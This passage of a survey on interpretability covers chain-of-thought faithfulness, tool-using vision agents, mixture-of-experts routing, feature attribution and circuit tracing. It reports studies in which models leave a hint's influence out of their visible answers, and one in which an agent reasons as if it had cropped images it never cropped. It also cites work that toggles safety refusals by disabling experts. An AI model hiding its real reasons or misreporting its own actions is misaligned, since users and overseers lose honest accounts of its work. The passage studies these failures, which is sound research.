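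Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can look a lot like a VisProg rationale, but nothing executes it. The network that wrote the reasoning also produces the answer, and it still has the original question as input, so it can give an answer that the reasoning doesn't support. When Somov and colleagues edited such reasoning, the models' answers often didn't follow the edits, whereas a Python interpreter always runs a program as edited.

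Researchers often test written reasoning by planting a hint. They add something like "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, keep the cases where the model switches to B, and check whether it mentions the professor. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied a test of this kind to reasoning models with downloadable weights. These models produce a long stretch of "thinking" text before a shorter visible answer. In 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the model, the results were:

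| Where the hint was mentioned | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the thinking and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the thinking | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the answer would have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time, far more often than someone who could read the thinking text. The gap was wider for GPT-OSS-120B in *Lie to Me* (2026), where 93.0% of its thinking texts and none of its answers acknowledged hints.

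These percentages depend on how researchers decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. *Lie to Me* measured the overall rate of faithful reasoning with two automatic methods and got 69.7% and 82.6%. The first study searched for keywords, but a model can mention the professor without revealing that the professor's remark changed its answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) goes further and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint at all. This seems right in some cases. If the hint leads a model to look for arguments for B, and those arguments settle the answer, the written reasoning is incomplete but not false. Finding out what happened requires intervening. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting the model from different points in its reasoning, which can show whether the hint acts at a particular sentence or through a slight bias that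 builds up gradually.

A hint could also influence a visual program, since a language model writes it. If someone added "I think it's five" to the muffin question, Codex might write a program that simply returns 5, but anyone reading the code could see that. A hint that doesn't change the program can't affect its execution. However, the code might not show why Codex made a choice that looks reasonable either way, such as searching for "kid" instead of "person". Omitted influences are therefore still possible, but only at the stage when Codex writes the program.

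### Agents that look at pictures with tools

Work on visual programs continues. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025), for instance, reports a gain of 2.6 points on GQA with newer vision models as modules. But in many recent systems, a single multimodal model, which takes both images and text as input, controls the whole process. It writes code, perhaps to crop and enlarge part of a photograph, receives the result, and then either writes more code or gives its answer.

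Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, compared models with and without tools. V* and HR-Bench test whether a model can find small details in large photographs, and the other two benchmarks consist of mathematical problems with pictures. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Tools | V* | HR-Bench 8K | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | no | 75.0 | 63.6 | 67.9 | 21.4 |
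| The same, trained as FaithEyes | yes | 87.4 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | no | 87.9 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | no | 86.4 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 53.9 |
| The same, trained as FaithEyes | yes | 89.9 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 46.1 |

Learning to use tools helped both small models on most tests, although the extra training may have helped in other ways too. But the newer model's MathVision score fell by almost 8 points. The newer model without tools beat the older one with tools on everything in the table except V*. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) notes that several earlier record scores on BLINK, another visual benchmark, came from methods without tools. All the models in the table are small enough for researchers to train themselves, so the results may differ for the strongest models of 2026.

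The agents' traces are easy to inspect but explain less than ViperGPT's. The agents really did make every crop shown in them. But ViperGPT's answer is its program's return value, while an agent writes its answer freely after seeing both the crop and the original photograph. The agent can therefore ignore the crop, just as *exist* ignores *filter* in the bypass model of the red cube example.

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the crops were at least relevant. For questions from V* that two agents had answered correctly, GPT-4o judged whether any of the crops contained the object in question. At least one crop did in 57% of cases for the agent DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. In the other cases, the agents answered correctly despite cropping the wrong place. A third agent, Thyme, called its tools in fewer than 10% of its attempts and often reasoned as if it had made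 a crop when it hadn't.

Hou and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards correct answers and, in some systems, any use of a tool. They trained their own agent, CodeV, with an additional reward for crops that show something useful. Its crops were relevant roughly 1.3 to 2 times as often as those of the other agents that regularly used tools. Its accuracy on V* was almost the same as that of DeepEyes (84.8% against 84.3%), so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

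FaithEyes has the model judge its own crops, both to earn a reward in training and to decide whether to try again. On HR-Bench 8K, 53.1% of its correct answers that involved processed images had at least one helpful image, compared with 4.6% when Wang and colleagues left out both uses of the judgment. These figures may somewhat overstate how well the system performs, because the large model that scored the images had also written the explanations from which FaithEyes learned to judge them.

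Both teams call this measure faithfulness, but, like the scores in the 2020 audit, it doesn't show whether a step affects the answer. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study that tested this by corrupting the intermediate pictures and found that the models' predictions hardly changed.

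## Networks that learn their own routing, including mixture-of-experts language models

The vision models in VisProg and ViperGPT had known tasks before a language model called them. In other input-adaptive networks, the modules start with random parameters and no assigned task, and training determines both what each module computes and which inputs it receives. The layout then identifies modules only by number, such as "module 3, module 17".

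### Routing by similarity

Gondal, Rahaman and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Inference with Neural Interpreters*, built an image network from modules they call functions. Each function has a signature, a vector that determines which inputs it receives, and a code, a vector that adapts a shared network to the function's own computation. The system cuts a picture into patches, and a small network gives each patch a type vector t. A function with signature s then contributes to the patch in proportion to

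exp(−(1 − s · t) / σ)

where σ is a learned constant. The closer the type is to the signature, the larger the contribution, and functions that are too far away contribute nothing. The network then computes a new type for the changed patch and routes it again, so a patch can pass through the same function several times.

The team used a toy problem built from AND, OR and NOT, with the same product-logic formulas that FuzzCR uses, to test whether the functions are reusable. They trained a network to compute 20 random combinations of these operations and then adapted it to 10 new ones. Training only a new input vector for each new combination gave an R² of 0.920, where 1 is a perfect fit. Retraining the routing as well gave 0.986, and retraining everything gave 0.995. Rerouting therefore closed 87% of the gap while the functions stayed fixed. This is decent evidence that the functions are reusable,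 although some of the gain could come from adjusting more parameters. The test doesn't show which operation, if any, a given function computes.

*Neural Attentive Circuits* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) gives each module a signature, and modules with similar signatures are likely to exchange information. In one version, a generator takes a sentence and produces a signature and a code for every module. The resulting network then classifies the sentence as true or false of two photographs. The sentences and photographs came from NLVR2, the dataset also used in the 2020 audit of module networks.

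To see what the generator had learned, the team wrote out each sentence's connection graph in one trained model as a list of about 50,000 link probabilities. They then plotted each list as a point on a plane using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together. Sentences tended to land near others of the same kind: those that give an exact number of objects, those with vague amounts such as "many", those that only state that something is present, and those about spatial relations. Sentences that need similar skills therefore seem to get similar graphs.

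This picture is weak evidence about how the network reasons. The generator takes the sentence as input, so similarly worded sentences will tend to get similar graphs regardless of what the modules do afterwards. CLIP, a pretrained model, supplied the generator's text input, and a plot of CLIP's sentence vectors might show the same clusters. t-SNE can also make groups look more separate than they are. The network answered only about 64% of items correctly on a true-or-false task, so many of the sentences in the clusters must have received wrong answers.

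The generator also changes the codes from sentence to sentence, so module 17 may compute something different each time. If it does, no fixed name could describe it. A better test would run a sentence with the graph from another sentence of the same type, then with the graph from a sentence of a different type, and compare how much performance drops.

### A test where the right modules are known

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated their data from known rules, so they did not have to guess at meanings. Each example contains numbers x and a label c showing which rule applies. If x is (1, 2), for instance, the right output is 3 when c selects addition and 2 when it selects multiplication. The modular networks had as many modules as there were rules, so the ideal solution was one module per rule.

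The team used several measures of how close a network came to this solution. One measure of collapse, the failure to use some modules, is

C = 1 − R · min p(m)

where R is the number of rules and p(m) is module m's share of the work. One measure of specialization is

S = 1 − I(m; r) / log R

where I(m; r) is the mutual information between modules and rules, or how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. Lower is better for both. With four equally common rules, the formulas give these values:

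| Routing | Collapse C | Specialization S |
|---|---|---|
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 |
| Two modules handle one rule each, one handles two, one is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |

The last row matters for language models, because it shows that a network can use all its modules equally without any specialization.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. Some had no modules, and some were ordinary modular networks that learned their own routing. In a third group, the routing could depend only on c, not on the numbers in x. In a fourth, the researchers set the routing by hand to the ideal solution.

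The networks with ideal routing performed best in most of the comparisons, so the right division of labor was possible and useful, but training didn't produce it. The ordinary modular networks specialized better than random routing would, but remained far from the ideal, and both collapse and specialization got worse as the number of rules grew. Basing the routing on c alone improved specialization only marginally. A shortage of data can't have caused these problems, since every training step used new examples. However, the team didn't tune the training settings for each model, so more careful training might have narrowed the gap.

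The ordinary modular networks still generally performed better than the networks without modules, though often only slightly. Someone who saw only that comparison might have concluded that the modules had learned the rules.

### How a language model routes a token

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) language models use learned routing on a much larger scale. Where an ordinary, or dense, language model has one feed-forward network per layer, an MoE layer has many experts, and its router gives each of them a score based on the token's current vector x. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

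y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its weight, calculated from its score. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. If the model applies a softmax to the two highest scores, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 · E₁(x) + 0.27 · E₂(x). The other two experts don't run, so the architecture is input-adaptive in the strict sense.

Anyone who runs the model can record the route exactly, but the record is too large to read. Mixtral, an MoE model described in a 2024 report, has 32 layers and picks 2 of 8 experts for each token in each layer. For a 1,000-token answer, the record consists of 32,000 pairs of expert numbers with their weights. There are 28 possible pairs per layer, so a token can take 28³², or about 2 × 10⁴⁶, different routes. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers, which allows more than 10⁵⁸³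 routes. The record also leaves out the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

A shorter description is possible only if the experts have roles that people can name.

### Why balanced use can work against specialization

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others get too little training to be useful. Developers often add a load-balancing penalty to prevent this. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyze a simplified version:

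L = ‖ mean of softmax(P h) − 1/E ‖²

P is the router's matrix, h is a token's vector, E is the number of experts, and the mean is over the tokens in a training batch. The penalty is zero when every expert gets an equal share.

If one batch is all Java code and the next is all recipes, the penalty pushes the router to spread each subject over all the experts. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give this as one reason to expect experts that handle unrelated subjects. They also argue that such mixtures are efficient, because Java and recipes rarely occur together and one expert can therefore use the same neurons for both with little interference.

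Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They prove that, when router scores are small, the penalty makes the router ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common. If the whole batch is Java, that includes the fact that the tokens are Java. The router of gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with such a penalty, suppressed the direction its token vectors shared, but the router of Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the load by another method, did not.

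The effect depends on how varied the batch is. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues in which models lost their specialization and used the same experts for every topic when the penalty applied to small batches. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites the same study as finding that balancing over the whole global batch makes specialization more pronounced. The open model OLMoE trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which probably covered many subjects. The Java example therefore explains less about OLMoE, unless OLMoE's penalty applied to smaller parts of each batch.

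### What the experts respond to

The Mixtral team looked for experts devoted to particular subjects and was surprised to find no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic" (2024 report, quoted by Lasy and colleagues). Mixtral may be unusual. Wang and colleagues think its experts specialize little because of how its developers trained it. Reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 found that these models tend to use different experts for texts from different fields. In work from 2026, researchers disagree mostly about how to describe that tendency.

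Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. They labelled all the experts in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, they found the 20 passages with the highest peaks in gᵢ(x) · ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, which measures how much the expert adds to a token's vector. A language model summarized these passages in a one-sentence label. They then gave the model 10 passages in which the expert was active and 10 in which other experts were active, and it judged which ones fitted the label. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

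Lasy and colleagues tested the same labelling method under harder conditions. They used 15 passages in which the expert was active and 85 in which it was not, which is close to how often a router picks any one expert. Their active passages also included ordinary ones, whereas Herbst and colleagues had drawn theirs from the expert's strongest moments. The average F1 scores were:

| Source of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
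|---|---|---|
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

The scores from the two tests aren't directly comparable, because a judge who always answers yes would get 0.67 in the first and 0.26 in the second. But on OLMoE the labels did worse than a list of frequent tokens, and 19% of them were so narrow that they scored zero. It seems that a label can accurately describe the inputs that activate an expert most strongly and still miss most of the other inputs it usually handles.

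Lasy and colleagues' method, RouterInterp, starts from 45 features that predict when the router picks an expert. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal vectors into parts that are easier to name. A language model combines them into one description, which often joins unrelated things with "or". One expert, for example, responds to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs. The descriptions are only a rough guide. On gpt-oss-20b, about half of the judge's matches between passages and experts were wrong.

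Lasy and colleagues measured how mixed the experts are by taking the 20 most predictive features for each one and sorting the features of all experts into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 expected for random features. The team had predicted that an expert's features would fall into a single group if each expert covered one coherent domain. That standard is strict, since a domain as broad as mathematics could easily take up several of the 50 groups. The results still suggest that experts are fairly mixed, though less than they would be by chance.

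### Clearer roles in a model with more experts

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found much clearer roles in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They also used sparse autoencoders, but they studied what the experts write instead of which tokens they receive. A layer's output is a weighted sum over its experts, so a feature's activation splits exactly into one part per expert:

fᵢ = Σ gⱼ · (wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ

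Here uⱼ is the output of expert j, wᵢ is the direction the autoencoder uses to detect feature i, and bᵢ is a constant. In layer 30, the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions on average, although the largest router weight averaged 23%. The team counted an expert as dominating a feature if its average share was at least 20%, and 62% of the layer's features had exactly one dominant expert.

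GPT-5.5 then wrote explanations for up to 2,000 of the features that each expert dominated, and judged whether they fitted a theme:

| Expert | Theme | Features that fit | Same theme in other experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These differences are large, but they come from four experts that Zhuo and colleagues chose as examples. Expert 72 covers both coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness, the kind of mixture Lasy and colleagues describe. Of the layer's 128 experts, 21 deal mainly with the form of a text, such as punctuation and encoding errors, so a search for experts on biology or law would miss them.

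The two teams' findings are compatible, because an expert may receive many kinds of tokens but contribute substantially to only some of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B also has 128 experts per layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b, so each can handle a narrower range of tokens. Applying both methods to the same model would show how much of the difference comes from the models, but nobody has done this yet.

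Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, suggest that the expert is the wrong unit to label. In six models, they scored every neuron inside the experts by the size of its contribution to texts from a given domain, such as medicine or code, and selected the top 6.25%. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Each domain's neurons were spread unevenly over experts that also served other domains. On average, 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons that belonged to only one domain, and the router favored those experts for text from that domain.

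Format mattered as well as subject. Within the same subject or language, multiple-choice questions and free-form text shared only 35% of their top neurons on average. Two samples in the same format shared more than 60%.

### Routes that don't follow the question

Wang and colleagues doubt that people can interpret routes without first understanding the vectors that the router takes as input. A router is a single matrix, so two tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. But tokens with similar vectors needn't be ones that a person would group under the same topic, and tokens with different vectors can also be routed to the same experts.

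The team took solutions that 60 models had written for 30 math competition problems, and checked which experts three MoE models used to process them. Solutions to the same problem written by different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about as many as solutions to different problems written by the same model. The experts may well respond to something meaningful, such as the writing model's style or format, but a person who knew only the problem couldn't predict the route.

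A model can also change its route between reading a question and answering it. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon. Its choice of experts differed only as it wrote its answer. An analysis that records only the prompt's route would therefore miss much of the specialization.

*The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) argues that much of the routing doesn't depend on a text's subject, because a "standing committee" of experts receives most of it in every domain. Wang and colleagues suggest that this committee handles what texts share, such as syntax, and that only the more peripheral experts are sensitive to the domain.

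### Are an expert's neurons easier to read?

Even if it is hard to say what an expert does as a whole, its neurons might be easier to interpret than those of a dense model. Herbst and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts and dense models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code. They trained a simple classifier to detect each concept from only 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron is largely dedicated to the concept. If the classifier needs dozens, the concept is spread across many neurons that probably do other things as well.

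Across 12 models, single neurons did much better in MoE experts than in dense networks, and the advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts, did better than Mixtral, which uses 25%. Size alone doesn't explain the result, because OLMoE beat the dense model OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters for each token.

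The comparison may favor the MoE models somewhat. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any expert in any layer, whereas a dense model had only one candidate per layer. They also tested each expert only on the tokens its router had sent it. The full samples contained equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, but routing can change that balance. If 90% of an expert's tokens have the concept, a classifier that always predicts the concept gets an F1 of 0.95. It would help to know how the dense models perform on the same filtered tokens.

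Interpretable neurons also wouldn't make the routing interpretable. If an expert had one neuron for preprocessor directives and another for spices, researchers still couldn't tell from the router's choice of that expert which neuron mattered.

### Testing the labels by changing the model

Herbst and colleagues tried to show that their labels describe what experts do to the output. For each of 30 experts in OLMoE, they had a language model write 20 new test sentences from the expert's label alone. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should become active at "the" and promote "room". They then ranked all the experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target word. The tested expert usually ranked first or at least in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it unselected 80% of the time.

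This is useful evidence that the labels predict routing, but it is weaker than it looks. OLMoE runs only 8 of 64 experts per token, so ranking in the top eight may mean little more than that the router chose the expert. Random routing would also leave any given expert out 87.5% of the time, so the 80% figure doesn't show unusual selectivity. Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, but they calculated each expert's contribution without removing or changing anything. If another expert would have promoted "room" just as strongly, removing the labelled one might make no difference. They themselves recommend checking labels by removing experts.

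Other researchers have disabled parts of a model to see what changes. Zhou and colleagues removed the top neurons for a domain and found that the models relied on them. Lasy and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which switching off a small set of experts reliably turned a model's safety refusals on or off. Another study removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code. Lasy and colleagues point out that such results show that an expert takes part in a behavior but don't rule out that it does other things too.

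The effect of removing experts can also depend on what the model is doing. Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers of gpt-oss-20b. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on the answers that followed, so testing on prompts alone would suggest that the other 20 experts hardly matter.

### Designing experts that people can name

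If there are more topics than experts, some experts have to handle several topics. One remedy is to use far more experts. Lasy and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2025), who built the model Monet, as showing that routing becomes easier to interpret as the number of experts grows. They describe the routing in MoE-X, a model by Yang and colleagues (2025), as only somewhat interpretable, and they object that the model needs more experts than would make the best use of computing power. High-performing open models use fewer experts than MoE-X does.

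*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) instead uses the simplest possible experts, which are rank-1, meaning that each can only add a multiple of one fixed vector. Interventions on experts from 10 semantic categories changed the model's output in the expected direction. This supports the idea that an expert can have a meaning that affects the output, and most labels for larger models have not been tested this way. But the models had only 76 to 84 million parameters, and the researchers picked out eight of the ten categories by hand. When they grouped the experts automatically, 73.5% did not fit into any group.

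## Post-hoc explanations under the same tests

Labeling the experts of a trained language model is itself a form of post-hoc explanation, but most post-hoc methods need no experts or modules and work on ordinary fixed networks. Built-in traces have a mixed record on the tests so far, which counts against them only if post-hoc methods do better.

### Three ways to score an input

A gradient saliency map measures how sensitive the model's output is to each part of the input. If S(x) is the network's score for "dog" on picture x, the map is

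E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A large value at a pixel means a tiny change there would change the score a lot. For the simple model S = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the map is (3, −2) for every input. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, doesn't look inside the model at all. To explain how a model classified a text, it deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each altered text z, and fits a simple linear model g to the results by minimizing

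Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the original model, z′ records which words remain, and π(z) gives more weight to texts close to the original. The explanation is the few words with the largest weights in g. In one example, a classifier distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. So a post-hoc explanation can expose a bad model that looks good on a test set. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that a linear model may fit badly even close to the input, and that no list of picture regions can explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro".

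SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The players are the n input features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. This amounts to revealing the features one at a time and averaging the change that feature i makes over all possible orders.

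Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example small enough to work by hand. The model has two features, and all four inputs are equally likely:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose we want to explain the output for (1, 1). The expected output is 0.75 if we know neither feature, 1 if we know only x₁, 1.25 if we know only x₂, and 1 if we know both. The scores are therefore

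φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

φ₂ = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The scores add up to 0.25, the difference between the actual output and the average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that only these scores have both this property and two other reasonable properties. Calculating them exactly requires v for every set of features, which is over a million sets for 20 features, so the SHAP software usually estimates them.

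### A deciding feature with a score of zero

When x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, yet SHAP gives x₁ no importance and x₂ all of it. Létoffé and colleagues call such scores misleading and describe similar cases with continuous models. *The Explanation Game* (2025) explains how to construct such cases. SHAP averages over inputs that have nothing to do with the prediction, here the two rows with x₁ = 0, so changing the outputs in those rows can produce almost any scores.

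SHAP's score of zero is correct as a measure of x₁'s average effect. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output by 0.25 and learning it second lowers it by 0.25, so the two effects cancel. But most people would take a score of zero to mean that the feature didn't matter.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with their own tool, nuSHAP, which sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are enough to fix the output and to 0 otherwise. In the example, nuSHAP gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. On real data, they scored the agreement between the two tools' lists of top features from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average was below 0.5 on eight of eleven datasets and zero on handwritten digits, but 0.84 on a small iris dataset. They concluded that there is "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the iris data. Also, nuSHAP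 checked its guarantees only on a sample of inputs, so its rankings aren't a perfect standard.

SHAP scores also depend on how the data represent a feature, according to *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025). That matters when someone treats a high score for age or race as a sign of discrimination.

### Scrambling the weights

A saliency map can look convincing and have little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

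Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps as before, as did a version of Grad-CAM that uses it. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients, which combine the input with gradients averaged along a path from a blank picture, gave mixed results. Their positive and negative values soon stopped matching the original, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled many layers.

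A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit as relevant.

Later work made the conclusions about individual methods less certain. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that don't modify the gradients respond to scrambled weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. If a picture contains a single object, a good map and an edge detector will both outline it. The researchers therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. The 2018 result seems to show that the method is weak on certain pictures, not that its maps are always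 independent of the model.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the same test to the built-in explanations of HiT, an image classifier designed to be interpretable. HiT passed, since its maps changed substantially. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it describes them correctly.

Some layouts would not meet even that standard. The 2015 module network of Andreas and colleagues uses rules to choose its layouts, so scrambling every module's weights would turn the answers into noise but leave every layout unchanged. The attention maps in the trace would change, so any evidence about what the modules learned has to come from the maps.

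### Do the highlights help people?

In 2018, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had 280 online workers predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about photographs. Each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different pictures. Some predicted whether the model would be right, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 pictures, some workers learned after each guess what the model had done. The results on the last 50 were:

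| Prediction | Best simple guess | People without feedback | People with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is right | 58.3% | 62.7% | 75.8% |
| The model's exact answer | 31.4% | 21.3% | 51.1% |

Feedback helped a lot, but explanations made no significant difference, with or without feedback. The explanations were the model's confidence in its top five answers, its attention maps, and Grad-CAM. Only Grad-CAM is strictly post-hoc, because the other two come directly from the model's own computation. The negative result therefore applies equally to saliency maps and to attention as a built-in explanation.

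The Grad-CAM maps may still have contained useful information. A small neural network that received the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 65% for one that received the question and features of the picture. Both networks trained on far more than 50 examples, so the people may not have had enough practice to learn what the maps revealed.

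An explanation can fail because it is wrong about the model or because people can't use it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated the two by inventing a classifier whose rule they knew. It sorted curves by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap showed 200 participants where to look. In some groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted stretch so that it only partly covered the right place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 new curves:

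| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so faithfulness mattered, although the difference between the top two rows could be chance. But even with perfectly placed heatmaps, many participants stayed near 50%, and most couldn't say what the classifier was looking for. The heatmap showed where the decisive stretch was but not which feature of it mattered. A module name such as *find[peak]* would identify that feature if the name is accurate. This is a plausible advantage of named traces, but no participant in this study saw one.

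Researchers increasingly replace the human participants with language models, because human studies are slow and expensive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses such a test to compare feature scores, described in words, with the reasons a model writes for its own answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that written reasons have helped much more than feature scores in studies of this kind. It also warns that the language model can make its prediction without using the explanation, in which case a good prediction is weak evidence that the explanation was useful.

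### Tracing a graph inside a fixed network

The methods described so far score the input but don't show the steps between input and output. Researchers use circuit tracing to look for those steps. The result resembles a layout, except that nobody designed the parts and no controller chose them.

The first obstacle is that a single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, the tool behind RouterInterp's expert descriptions, gets around this by rewriting an internal vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

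a = ReLU(Wx + b)

x ≈ Σ aᵢ · dᵢ

Training keeps the sum close to x and penalizes large values of a, so most aᵢ are zero. Each direction dᵢ is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at texts where aᵢ is high.

An autoencoder shows which features are present but not how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a transcoder, which learns to predict the output of the model's feed-forward layers. In this version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. The paper replaces the feed-forward layers with these features and traces how one feature leads to another in the resulting replacement model.

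The replacement isn't exact, so for each prompt the researchers add a correction that makes its output match the original's. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. One feature's direct effect on another is then the first feature's activation times a weight. For example, an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 give a contribution of 0.6. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows.

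In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. In the notation of module networks, this path would be capital(state[Dallas]). The graph also contained shortcuts, so the two-step path was only part of the computation.

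The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but not the features for naming a capital, and the model gave other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Geiger and colleagues used the same kind of swap on small networks, and it provides better evidence than there is for the traces of most module networks.

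Some of the agreement in these tests is automatic, because the procedure holds early activations at their altered values, so effects on features in those layers must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. But a large enough disturbance might change the output regardless of what the features mean. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) controls for this by altering an equal number of randomly chosen features in the same layers.

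The method can also find steps that don't appear in the text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second line, which ended in that word. Changing those features affected the final word only if the researchers did it at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

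### How much the graphs account for

There is no single figure for the share of a model's behavior that these graphs explain. Researchers have measured several different things:

| What they measured | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model picks the same next token, without corrections | 18-layer research model | 50% |
| Influence from prompt to answer that passes through features instead of corrections | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 80% |
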